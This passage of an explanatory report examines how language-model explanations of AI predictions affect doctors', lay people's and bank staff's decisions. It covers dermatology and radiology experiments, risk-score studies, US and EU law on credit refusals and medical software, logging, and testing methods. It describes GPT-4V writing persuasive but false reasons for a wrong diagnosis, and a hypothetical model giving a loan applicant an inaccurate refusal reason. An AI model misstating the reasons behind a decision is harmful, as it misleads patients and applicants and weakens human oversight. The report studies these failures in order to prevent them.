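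Some participants saw only the classifier's prediction and its confidence. Others saw the prediction with a heat map of the photograph, with similar images, or with a short text by GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can process images. The researchers gave GPT-4V the photograph and the classifier's prediction, right or wrong, and told it to list the reasons for that prediction. It had no information about how the classifier worked, so its text did not describe how the classifier had reached the prediction.

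The table shows how advice changed accuracy, in percentage points.

| What participants saw | Advice right | Advice wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Text by GPT-4V | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

*When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (Digital Health Insights, 2026) gives the same figures as percentages instead of percentage points, which makes the harm sound smaller than it was. For someone who would have judged 70 of 100 photographs correctly, a drop of 21.1 points leaves about 49 correct, while a drop of 21.1% leaves about 55.

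Like the persuasive explanation in the invented example, the written explanation had the best overall result but the worst result when the advice was wrong. The gap between the effects of right and wrong advice was 23.2 points with the prediction alone and 34.5 points with the explanation, a statistically significant increase. The extra loss from wrong advice, tested separately, was not significant (p = 0.11). The evidence that the explanation made people depend more on the advice is therefore stronger than the evidence for the exact size of the harm.

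The overall gain also depends on the classifier's accuracy. If people reacted the same way to a less accurate classifier, the text would do worse than the prediction alone once fewer than about 58% of predictions were right. Across all formats, advice mostly helped people avoid false alarms. It raised accuracy by 11.1 points on harmless moles but by a non-significant 0.5 points on melanomas.

Participants had trouble judging the quality of the text. Three dermatologists had rated the explanations, and when the advice was right, people gained more from GPT-4V's low-quality texts than from low-quality heat maps or similar images. When the advice was wrong, the text also weakened the link between people's confidence and their accuracy. In one case, the classifier misclassified an unusual but harmless mole as a melanoma, and GPT-4V supported the mistake by writing that the mole's two halves did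 not match, which a lay person would have had little basis to dispute.

The researchers also looked at "deferential" participants, who gave correct answers only when the classifier was right. Before seeing any advice, these participants were right 65.8% of the time, compared with 72.5% for everyone else. This suggests that the people who most need help are the easiest to mislead, although part of the link comes from how "deferential" was defined. Each person saw only two photographs with wrong advice, and someone who is bad at judging moles may well get both wrong without following the advice.

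### Physicians and the same kind of text

In the other experiment, 153 primary care physicians looked at photographs of skin conditions and typed in their own diagnoses. This was much harder than telling melanomas from moles, and unaided they were right only 11.5% of the time. The prediction alone raised their accuracy by 25.8 percentage points, and the prediction with GPT-4V's text raised it by 17.7.

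The difference of 8.1 points was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval ran from about 21 points worse with the text to 4 points better, so the text may have done harm and is unlikely to have helped much.

Wrong advice barely changed the physicians' accuracy in any format. The researchers take this as a sign that medical knowledge protects against bad explanations. However, the physicians' accuracy started at 11.5%, so it had little room to fall. The measure also counts only correct diagnoses, so it would not detect a physician switching from one wrong diagnosis to the classifier's wrong diagnosis.

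Better evidence for the protective effect comes from comparing the physicians with 320 medical students who did the same task. After adjustment for other differences, the share of deferential people was 6.7 percentage points lower among the physicians. It was also lower among people who said they knew more about skin disease.

The text may also have helped physicians judge which of their diagnoses were likely to be right. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with the text and 0.08 without any advice. This could be useful even if the diagnoses were no better, because a doctor who knows a diagnosis is doubtful can order a test or refer the patient.

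The advice in this experiment was also unusually accurate, because the researchers chose photographs for which the classifier would be right about 79% of the time. On the full set of test images, the classifier averaged only 48% accuracy on the four main conditions. Physicians using it in practice would have to reject wrong advice far more often.

### Advice before or after a first judgement

Half the participants in each experiment made a diagnosis before they saw the advice. The other half saw the advice with the photograph, then reconsidered after the researchers hid the advice. The order made no significant difference to final accuracy, which differed between the two halves by 0.5 points among lay people and 2 points among physicians.

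Showing the advice first may still have made people more deferential. When the advice came first, the share of deferential people was 8.4 points higher on average among lay people and 19 points higher among physicians who saw GPT-4V's text. Lead author Orson Xu says in *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a news article from his own department, Columbia DBMI, that the effect was visible even among physicians. But none of these differences was significant after adjustment. The 153 physicians were divided into eight groups of about 19, so 19 points is a difference of three or four physicians.

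Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* describes a design that follows from this concern, in which the software asks for the user's own diagnosis and then suggests other conditions to consider. This order could make the suggestions less useful, because earlier research on diagnostic software found that suggestions helped physicians most when they came before a first hypothesis and did little afterwards.

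### Radiologists and step-by-step explanations

A 2026 experiment had a more favourable result. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. The radiologists had 13.6 years of experience on average. This time the language model, GPT-4, made the diagnosis itself.

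One group worked without help. The other groups saw GPT-4's output as a short answer, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

| What radiologists saw | GPT-4's own accuracy | Change in radiologists' accuracy compared with no help | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 75% | +5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
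| Five ranked diagnoses | 65% for the first on the list | +2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% for the first on the list |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 30% |

Step-by-step reasoning also beat the short answer by 7.2 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 0.3 to 14.2. (The paper's abstract writes these figures as percentages.) Some of the short answers included a brief reason or repeated parts of the case, so they were not entirely free of explanation.

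Spitzer and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists recognise its mistakes, but their figures only weakly support this. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as with the short answer. They also followed 94% of correct diagnoses that came with a faulty explanation, so errors in the reasoning did not seem to deter them. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists did much worse with the ranked list, perhaps because a list of five diagnoses looks complete and discourages people from considering others.

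Some of the improvement came from better advice. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its own accuracy from 75% to 80%, which is one more correct case in 20. If that was the only case that changed, it could have added up to 5 points to the radiologists' accuracy. The researchers also did a separate comparison using only the cases where GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right in every format or wrong in every format. In those cases, radiologists were right 94% of the time with step-by-step reasoning, 96% with the ranked list and 90% with the short answer, and the reasoning had no significant advantage.

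That check leaves out the cases where a difference was most likely to appear. In another analysis, which kept all the cases and adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right, radiologists still did better with step-by-step reasoning. But GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists, so any format that made them follow it more often would probably have raised their average accuracy.

### Why the results differ

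The dermatology results show the effect of an explanation by itself more clearly than the radiology results do. In the dermatology work, everyone got advice from the same classifier, and the researchers varied only what came with it. In the radiology work, the instruction to reason step by step changed the diagnosis as well as the explanation.

GPT-4V also had the narrower task of giving reasons for a diagnosis it had received. Its prompt ruled out any other text, including doubts about a wrong diagnosis. A prompt that also asked for evidence against the diagnosis might have produced less persuasive but more useful text.

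The readers also differed. Radiologists worked in their own field and could compare GPT-4's reasoning with a written case and a scan. The primary care physicians had only a photograph, and most could not name the condition unaided. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* adds some support for the role of expertise. In that study, 76 dermatologists were right 79.9% of the time with AI advice alone and 82.7% of the time when explanations were added, though 34 improved and 20 got worse. An earlier study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, found that explanations increased dermatologists' trust, but that alone doesn't show they became better at judging when to trust the advice.

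Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so their relative importance is unclear. The dermatology set-up is the closer match to Ruth's clinic, because there too one model produces the result and a language model explains it. Ruth would correspond to the lay participants, and her doctor to the primary care physicians.

### Instructions and flags

Older research suggests that the wording of advice matters, as well as the reasons given for it. *Subtle biases in AI can influence emergency decisions* (Nadis, 2022) reports an experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 other people read summaries of calls to an invented crisis hotline. They decided whether to send medical help or, if the man in the call seemed likely to turn violent, the police.

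Some participants got advice from a model that was biased towards recommending the police for African American and Muslim men. The advice strongly influenced their decisions when it was prescriptive, meaning that it told them whom to call. When it was descriptive, and only flagged a risk of violence, their decisions remained unbiased, like those of people who got no advice.

The bias influenced clinicians as much as everyone else, whereas physicians in the dermatology experiment were resistant. This may be because medical training is little help in deciding when to call the police.

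Descriptive wording is not necessarily better than prescriptive wording, because if it makes a wrong flag easier to ignore, it may do the same for a correct one. In Ruth's case, "9%, above the 7.5% threshold" is descriptive and "start tablets" is prescriptive.

### When the advice is a probability

The dermatology and radiology experiments were about diagnoses, which are right or wrong. The hotline flags were about risk but gave no number. Ruth's 9% risk can't be right or wrong in the way a diagnosis can. Better-placed trust in a risk score means using it when it was calculated properly and applies to the patient, and questioning it otherwise. An explanation can help the doctor do this if it shows the inputs, including Ruth's smoking entry.

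Even a sound probability can affect decisions in unexpected ways. Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, recruited 2,140 lay people online. Some considered applications for government home-improvement loans, and others whether to detain defendants before trial. Half saw a risk score with no written explanation. The score gave the chance, rounded to the nearest 10%, that the applicant would default or that the defendant would miss court or be arrested again.

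A score can change how risky people think a case is, and it can also change how much risk they will accept. To separate these effects, the researchers had some participants estimate the risk and others make the decisions. They used the average estimate for each case to represent how risky the decision-makers believed it was.

In the loan cases, the scores made people's risk estimates more accurate and lowered the average estimate from 38.5% to 24.3%. Rejections hardly changed (22.1% without the scores and 23.1% with them), though the lower estimates should have reduced them. People had become more cautious at the same level of risk. When they estimated an applicant's risk at 30%, the chance of rejection was 8.7% without the scores and 18.8% with them. In simulations, better estimates alone would have cut rejections to 14.9%, but the added caution raised them by 8.3 points, to 23.2%.

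In the detention cases, the scores made decisions depend more on risk. People became less likely to detain defendants they saw as low-risk and more likely to detain those they saw as high-risk. Detention fell overall, but less for Black defendants than for white ones. The researchers estimated that the change in how people weighed risk widened the racial gap in detention by 1.9 points.

Participants didn't seem to notice the change. Those who saw the scores expressed less support for basing decisions on risk than those who didn't, although they relied on risk more. Judges and loan officers might react differently. The estimates and decisions also came from different people, so the result depends on the average estimates in one group reflecting what the other group believed. Still, Green and Chen's experiment shows that more accurate beliefs about risk don't always lead to the decisions one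 would expect.

A doctor who sees Ruth's 9% could likewise start to give her heart risk more weight than the side effects of tablets or her own wishes. A written account of everything that could go wrong with her heart might strengthen this effect, though the experiment didn't test written accounts. Showing the guideline's 7.5% threshold beside the score might limit it, because the threshold already accounts for the benefits and harms of treatment. The people deciding on loans had to choose for themselves how much risk was too much, without such a threshold.

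## Who is responsible when a language model explains or changes a score?

A real lender that turns an applicant down often has to give a true reason, which the volunteers in Green and Chen's loan experiment did not have to do.

Omar, a hypothetical applicant, asks an American bank for a loan. The bank's risk model puts his chance of default within two years at 15%, and the bank refuses anyone above 12%. The average applicant scores 8%. Omar is using 88% of the credit on his cards, which adds 5 percentage points. His short credit history adds 2.5, and his income, which is slightly better than average, subtracts 0.5. A language model drafts the refusal letter, which gives low income as the reason. An employee reads the letter, notices nothing odd and approves it.

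Suppose raising Omar's income by a third would lower his score only to 14.8%, while cutting his card use to 30% would lower it to 10% and get him the loan. He may now look for extra work when he should be paying down his cards.

### What each party controlled

| Party | What it controlled | What it could have known |
|---|---|---|
| Maker of the risk model | The formula, its documentation and the list of factors sent with each score | How to identify the main factor in any score, but not what the letter would contain |
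| Supplier of the language model | The model's general behaviour and its updates | That such models sometimes misstate reasons, but nothing about Omar |
| Bank | The choice of both models, the prompt, any automatic checks, the employee's screen and workload | Everything in the case, including the mismatch between the factors and the letter |
| Employee | Whether the letter went out | Only the 15% and the letter, because the screen left out the factors |

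The employee was the last person who could have stopped the letter, but had the least information about it. The bank had both the list of factors and the letter, and could have compared them with a short piece of code. A contract might let the bank recover money from a supplier, but the bank would still have its own duty to Omar.

### Reasons for a credit refusal in the United States

That duty comes from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, requires the reasons a lender gives to be specific and to include the principal ones. Telling Omar only that his score was too low would not be enough. The official comments add that the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and that the lender may not leave out a principal reason.

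Omar's letter therefore breaks a settled rule, because it omits the main factor and gives his income, which helped him, as the cause of the refusal. Software that checked only whether the stated reason was an input to the scoring model would have approved the letter, since income was an input.

The rule requires a much shorter explanation than a language model tends to write. A lender can give "length of residence" as a reason without explaining how or why it counted against the applicant, and listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help. The bank could have copied "share of card limits in use" and "length of credit history" from a table. Using a language model to write the letter doesn't change who made the decision or what explanation the bank owes Omar, but the model can introduce errors into that explanation.

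The principal reasons can be picked in several ways. One accepted method compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants, and another compares them with the average for applicants who only just passed. Other methods are acceptable if their results are substantially similar. SHAP also measures against an average, which suggests that it will often qualify, but this inference is weaker for models whose inputs interact strongly.

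Suppose Omar had scored 10% and passed, but the language model overrode that score, raising it to 14% because his bank statements showed payments to a betting site. The comments cover lenders that combine a scoring system with a "judgmental" review. If an applicant passes the scoring stage but fails the review, the reasons given for refusal must come from the review. If the score falls in a grey band and the lender refuses after a review, the reasons must come from both stages. On that reading, Omar's letter should mention the betting payments, and a list of the risk model's factors would be wrong even if it explained the original 10% accurately.

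The comments were plainly written for human reviewers, since they refer to "the person making the decision". But Regulation B defines a judgmental system as any system other than an empirically derived, statistically sound scoring system, and an untested override seems to fit that definition. The classification also affects the use of age, which a statistically sound system may use as a predictor within limits but a judgmental system may use only under tighter restrictions. A bank whose validated model uses age might lose permission to use it that way once an untested step can change the result.

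To comply, the bank would also have to know why the language model changed the score, and the model's explanation may not reflect the actual reason. If the language model only reported the betting payments and a tested rule adjusted the score, the bank would know why the score changed.

Recent changes to the law haven't removed these duties. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* describes amendments that took effect on 21 July 2026 and mainly concern indirect discrimination, discouraging applicants and special-purpose credit programmes. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* still contains the accuracy requirement. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* shows that in May 2025 the agency withdrew two circulars on refusal notices, one of them about complex algorithms. The withdrawal removed the agency's explanation of how the rule applies to such algorithms but left the rule in force.

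The bank might have a defence under Regulation B, which excuses some inadvertent errors, including electronic ones, if the lender had procedures reasonably adapted to avoid them and corrects them once it discovers them. One garbled letter might qualify. A bank that never compared its letters with the factors would find this defence much harder to argue, because language models are known to misstate reasons and the comparison is easy to make.

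Suing a supplier under the same Act would be difficult. As the CFPB noted in one of the withdrawn circulars, the Act's requirements apply only to creditors, whereas the Fair Credit Reporting Act's notice duties apply to "any person" who takes adverse action based on certain information. A firm that only licenses a language model to a bank ordinarily isn't a creditor and doesn't take adverse action. A firm that decides applications on the bank's behalf would be more likely to count as a creditor, because Regulation B defines the term partly by regular participation in credit decisions.

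### Guidance for American banks

Omar's letter involves two models, and the main guidance on bank models covers only one of them. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other regulators in April, replaced the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7. It applies to statistical models such as the bank's risk model. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving" but leaves banks to work out suitable controls for it. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and failing to follow it doesn't by itself bring supervisory criticism.

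The accompanying notice from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also rescinded a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring and announced plans to ask for information about banks' use of AI. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* says bankers have to sort out many of the concerns about AI themselves, which seems a fair complaint.

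The risk model stays within the guidance's scope even when a language model handles its output. The guidance advises banks to consider dependencies among models, do more analysis when they use a model beyond its original purpose, and compare results with real outcomes. An override adjusts the output of a covered model, so there is a good argument for testing the adjusted scores too, though the regulators haven't said this explicitly.

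In November the OCC published a separate framework for its examiners, *Super Intelligence* (2026). It covers what most people call AI, mainly the generative and agentic systems that the April guidance leaves out. The OCC suggests judging a use by its possible consequences rather than its technical sophistication. A simple agent that can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps with internal drafting.

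By that standard, a language model that can change Omar's score needs stronger controls than one that words his letter. But the letter still differs from internal drafting, because Omar will act on it and the law governs its contents. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) points out that the framework creates no enforceable standards for banks, and that using AI doesn't change their underlying legal obligations.

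### Clinical software and the FDA

In Ruth's clinic, the first legal question is whether the software is a medical device at all. Section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act exempts some decision-support software from that category. Broadly, it must meet four conditions:

- It doesn't analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns from devices that record such signals.
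- It displays or analyses medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that she doesn't have to rely primarily on the software.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) loosened its guidance on these conditions in January 2026, notably for software that offers a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. But guidance can't change the statute, and the exemption covers only software for professionals. If Ruth used the chatbot at home to decide about tablets, its maker couldn't rely on this exemption.

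There is a fairly good argument that a published formula with visible inputs meets the fourth condition. Narration could strengthen that argument by showing Ruth's doctor which values the equations used. It could also weaken the argument if it gives a false reason, because the doctor then isn't reviewing the real basis for the 9%. An override makes the argument harder still, because she can't use the published equations to see where a changed score came from. These are inferences from the statute, and the FDA could weigh the details differently.

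Other rules apply when the risk model is already a cleared device. Under 21 CFR 807.81, a manufacturer must make a new submission before a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or a major change in intended use. Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets the FDA approve a plan for certain changes in advance, so the manufacturer can make them without a new submission each time.

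Letting a language model alter the score would very likely be a significant change, since it changes the number doctors act on, but adding a sentence that copies the score accurately might not be. It is less clear who must file if the hospital, rather than the manufacturer, adds the language model, because filing duties fall mainly on manufacturers. A manufacturer that never planned for a language model may not know the hospital has added one.

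### Scores and decisions in the European Union

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. If Omar had applied in Vienna, his bank might have argued that this restriction didn't apply because an employee refused the loan. *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* (Ankolekar, 2026) describes the paradox that having a human decide, which is meant to protect people, can weaken their claim to an explanation.

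The EU's Court of Justice held in its SCHUFA judgment (C-634/21) of December 2023 that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had argued that it only supplied scores and that its customers made the decisions. Under that reading, the agency would not have to explain the score to applicants even though it knew how the score worked, and the lender would have to explain it but might not be able to.

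A mobile phone company refused someone a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, the EU Court of Justice held that the person was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Explaining how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, but handing over a complex formula would not. A company that pleads trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's.

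For Omar, a sentence such as "with card use at 30%, your score would have been 10%" is the kind of explanation the Court had in mind. A language model may help make it readable. The letter about his income would fail, however readable, because it doesn't describe what the bank actually applied.

Neither judgment involved a language model. The reasoning in SCHUFA suggests that if a bank relied heavily on a score that a language model had changed, producing the changed score would be the automated decision. The procedure "actually applied" would then include the language model's step, so an account of the original risk model alone would be incomplete. A court could well accept this argument, but the two cases don't settle it.

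The AI Act goes further for credit. It lists scoring individuals' creditworthiness as a high-risk use. Article 86 entitles people to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, if the decision significantly affects them and they consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision doesn't have to be fully automated, so people would still have this right if an employee approved it.

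Ruth's position is weaker than Omar's. Ankolekar treats the Act as a legal basis for patients to seek explanations, but Article 86 covers only the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring and emergency triage. Most medical software is instead classed as high-risk because it is a regulated medical device, so Article 86 doesn't cover it.

Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a company takes on the original provider's duties if it substantially modifies a high-risk system or gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose. A bank that lets a general chatbot change credit scores would probably fall under one of these rules. If the bank uses the chatbot only to word letters, it has a better case that neither rule applies, as long as the letters don't make the scoring system harder to oversee.

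The high-risk duties were due to apply to credit scoring from 2 August 2026. EU lawmakers have since moved to postpone them to December 2027, so a bank would need to check the amended timetable to know whether they are binding yet. The two judgments rest on the GDPR, so they don't depend on that date.

### Does a human approver settle the matter?

Putting one person's name on a decision helps because Omar knows whom to ask, the employee may notice something the software can't, and someone who has to answer for a letter has a reason to read it. The OCC relied on the same idea for its own framework, which it prepared with AI assistance and then had "reviewed, edited, and approved by a human".

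But suppose the employee approved 400 letters in an eight-hour day, including Omar's, which left her 72 seconds for each. She saw the score and the letter, and needed a supervisor's permission to send a letter back. "Low income" is a believable reason for refusing a loan, and doubling her time would not have helped, because her screen didn't show the one fact that could have exposed the mistake. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish uses the title phrase for people who are blamed for failures in automated systems they had little control over.

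Expertise doesn't fully protect people from being misled by software. Ankolekar cites a study in which wrong software suggestions biased radiologists reading mammograms towards a wrong diagnosis, whatever their level of experience. An approver who has already deferred to the software doesn't provide a second judgement.

Laws and supervisory guidance increasingly require human oversight to involve more than a signature. Article 26 of the AI Act requires banks and other deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that overseers can disregard or reverse an output, and can remain aware of their tendency to rely on it too much. In the OCC framework, as Morrison Foerster summarise it, someone who monitors a system needs the "authority and practical ability to intervene". The Federal Reserve advises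 that people who challenge models have expertise, independence and enough standing to bring about change. That advice is for model reviewers rather than people approving letters, but an approver without expertise, independence and standing can't do much either.

The reply to the human-approver argument is largely right, but the employee would deserve part of the blame if she had the list of factors, enough time and the power to stop the letter, and approved it without reading it. Whether she had those things depends mostly on the bank, which designed her screen and set her workload. Under Regulation B, the bank remains responsible for giving Omar accurate reasons either way.

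Comparing a letter with a list of factors is also a poor use of an employee's time, since code can do it without getting tired. That time would be better spent on questions code can't settle, such as whether Omar or someone who shares his account made the betting payments.

### What the record must hold

To find out months later what happened to Omar, an investigator would need records made at the time, because running the language model again might produce a different letter. The table lists what the investigator would need and where each item could go in MedLog, a logging system for medical AI described in *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025).

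| Item | In Omar's case | What it helps to establish | MedLog field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs and their sources | Card use of 88%, from a dated credit report | Whether the score used the right facts | Inputs |
| Original score and factors | 15%; card use +5, history +2.5, income −0.5 | The real reasons for the refusal | Outputs, internal artifacts |
| Versions | Risk model, language model and the software joining them | Whether an update caused the error | Model, header |
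| Prompt | The exact instructions and data sent | Whether the language model received the factors | Inputs |
| Text shown | The draft, and the letter as sent | Whether anyone edited it | Outputs |
| Override | None; otherwise the old score, new score and evidence | Which step produced the final number | A linked record |
| Final action | Refusal, with the approver's name and the time | Who could have stopped it | User, outcomes |

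The prompt is easy to overlook but may matter most, because Omar's letter would not show who caused the error. If the bank's software left the list of factors out of the prompt, the language model had to invent a reason, and the bank's engineers caused the error. If the prompt included the list and the language model still wrote "low income", the error came from the supplier's product, and the bank failed to catch it.

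MedLog is modelled on syslog, the standard that computer systems use to record events. MedLog creates one record each time a person or another program uses a model. The first message goes to the log when the model starts work, so a record exists even if the model fails. Later messages add the output, any feedback and the outcome. A shared identifier can link records, so an investigator could follow a case from the risk model to the language model and then to the person who acted.

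Noori and colleagues tried this logging in four places. The smallest trial, in Ho Chi Minh City, covered 15 patients and produced 3,406 records. The largest, on predicting whether patients in New York would attend appointments, covered 791,319 patients and produced about 2.9 million records. The trials show that logging on this scale is practical, but they don't test it on a case like Omar's, because none of the four tasks was a language model explaining or changing a risk score.

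The logs did reveal a problem that staff couldn't see. At an intensive care unit in Bern, a model called BEACON warned doctors of circulatory and respiratory failure. Among patients who would deteriorate within eight hours, its predicted risk fell as their last laboratory results got older. A doctor looking at one reassuring score couldn't have noticed that pattern. The logs also confirmed a complaint from staff, since 16.5% of alarms came in the first hour after admission, when doctors were already at the bedside. The hospital stopped sending those alarms to physicians.

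A bank would need to make some of MedLog's optional parts compulsory. For example, a hospital may choose not to keep internal artifacts, which could include the list of factors, or may keep them for only a sample of cases. Sampling is reasonable for studying average performance, but a bank can't know in advance which applicants will complain. Regulation B generally requires lenders to keep applications, the information used to evaluate them and any written reasons for 25 months after notifying a consumer. The AI Act's minimum for a system's automatic logs is only six months, unless other law requires longer.

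MedLog can also record what clinicians did after seeing an output, but its core fields don't include a copy of the approver's screen or the time the approver spent on it. In the case of Omar's letter, how much blame the employee deserves depends on what the screen showed and how long the employee spent on it.

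## How can the combined system be tested?

Records can show afterwards why Omar's letter gave the wrong reason. A test should catch that kind of mistake before the bank sends any letters. The test has to cover the whole system, because parts that work well separately can work badly together.

### Good alone, poor with people

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested three language models alone and then with people using them. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden severe headache, and agreed on the best action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

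The researchers then asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine themselves in one or two of the scenarios. They randomly assigned each person to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly a web search or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 responses.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when tested alone | Mentioned one when talking to a participant | Chose the right action when tested alone |
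|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of their final answers and chose the right action in less than 44.2%, whichever model they used. The control group chose the right action about as often, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the participants who used a model.

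Information was lost in both directions between participants and models. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important details. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were relevant. Participants were hardly better at picking out the relevant ones, since 38.7% of the conditions in their final answers were correct.

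Tests without human participants didn't predict these failures. The models sometimes scored above 80% on exam questions about conditions that fewer than 20% of their users identified. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with another language model playing the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but the simulated results for each scenario were unrelated to those of real people.

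The participants only imagined having their symptoms, the models date from 2024, and none of the models had a risk score to explain. Newer models may be better at asking for missing details. But Ruth's score also passes from her notes to the chatbot and from the chatbot to her doctor, and testing each step alone could miss information lost between steps.

### Six versions of the same system

A developer can start with past cases whose outcomes are already known. Ruth's clinic would need records from ten years ago, so an invented hospital makes an easier example. It predicts whether patients will return unexpectedly within 30 days of going home. The tester runs every case through six versions of the system:

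| Version | How it produces its output | Compare it with | What the difference shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone | The risk model uses the inputs already on record | Observed outcomes | How good the original score is |
| Extracted inputs | A language model takes the inputs from the notes, and the risk model calculates the score | Score alone | The effect of extraction |
| Narration | The language model also explains that score | Extracted inputs | Copying errors and false reasons |
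| Override | The language model may also change the score | Narration | The effect of the changes |
| Language model alone | The language model estimates the risk from the notes without seeing the score | Override | Whether the score still contributes |
| Statistical control | A simple regression combines the score with the facts that the language model found | Override | Whether the language model's judgement adds anything to those facts |

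The tester has to cut off each record at the time the hospital would have calculated the score. A note from a week later may mention the readmission itself, and a language model that reads it will appear more accurate than it is. Public datasets carry a similar risk, because the language model may have seen the cases in training.

A fair test of the language model alone requires recalibrating its risk estimates on a separate set of cases, which shows how much information they contain. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) tested such estimates on 31 datasets and found that they were often poorly calibrated even when they ranked people well. If the override version does no better than the recalibrated language model, the risk model is contributing little to the final number.

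### Why the statistical control matters

Suppose the override version beats the original score. The language model may have judged the patients well, or it may simply have found a useful fact that any method could have used. The statistical control separates these explanations with a regression such as

log-odds(event) = *a* + *b* × log-odds(score) + *c* × fact

The fact is 1 if the language model found, for example, that the patient has nobody to help at home, and 0 otherwise. The tester estimates *a*, *b* and *c* from earlier patients. Setting *c* to zero only recalibrates the score. This version is worth testing too, because recalibration can improve a miscalibrated score without any new facts.

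In this invented example, the hospital has 10,000 patients, all with a score of 10%. The language model finds that 300 have nobody at home, and 75 of those 300 (25%) return within 30 days. In case 1, the model raises all 300 scores to 30%. In case 2, it raises 150 of them to 40% and the other 150 to 20%. Of the 75 patients who return, 60 are in the 40% group and 15 are in the 20% group.

| Brier score among the 300 | Case 1 | Case 2 |
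|---|---|---|
| Score alone (10%) | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| Override | 0.190 | 0.170 |
| Statistical control (25%) | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |

The override improves on the score in both cases. In case 1, the regression does slightly better than the override, so the hospital should attribute the improvement to the fact the language model found, not to the number it chose. The hospital could keep using the language model to search the notes and drop the override. In case 2, the language model also distinguishes between patients who share that fact, which the regression can't do.

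Even then, the language model may have used something it didn't report, such as a daughter who lives next door. Adding that fact to the regression might close the gap. The tester should have the language model list its findings before it chooses a number, then give the regression the whole list. COMPOSER-LLM, the sepsis system in San Diego, already works much like the statistical control, because fitted calculators weigh the signs that its language model finds.

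### What to measure

**Calibration.** The tester compares predicted and observed rates for all cases, then separately for overridden and untouched cases. In case 1, the average prediction across all 10,000 patients is 10.6%, close to the observed rate of 10.45%. Among the 300 overridden patients, however, the prediction is 30% and the observed rate is 25%. *DIASENTINEL* (2026), a system of several AI agents that screens for diabetes, checks calibration separately for its high-, medium- and low-risk groups. It applies this check to the risk function's output, and a tester should repeat it on the final number the user sees.

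To calculate the **Brier difference**, the tester subtracts one version's squared error from the other's for each patient, then averages the differences. In case 1, the override improves the Brier score by 0.02 among the 300 patients, but by only 0.0006 across all 10,000. Testing both versions on the same patients makes such a small difference measurable, with a margin of error of about ±0.0006. Testing each version on its own 10,000 patients would give a margin of about ±0.007.

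**Net benefit.** Suppose the hospital offers home visits to patients with a risk of 20% or more. Nobody qualifies under the original score. Under the override in case 1, 75 patients who would return and 225 who wouldn't qualify for visits, for a net benefit of 75/10,000 − (225/10,000 × 0.25) = 0.0019. This is equivalent to finding about 19 patients in 10,000 who would return, with no false alarms. The hospital can weigh that benefit against the cost of running the system.

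Code can detect copying errors by checking whether each narration contains the right score, time period and threshold. It should check every narration, because small samples can miss rare errors. Finding no errors in 300 narrations is still compatible with a true error rate as high as about 1%. Finding none in 10,000 lowers that limit to about 0.03%.

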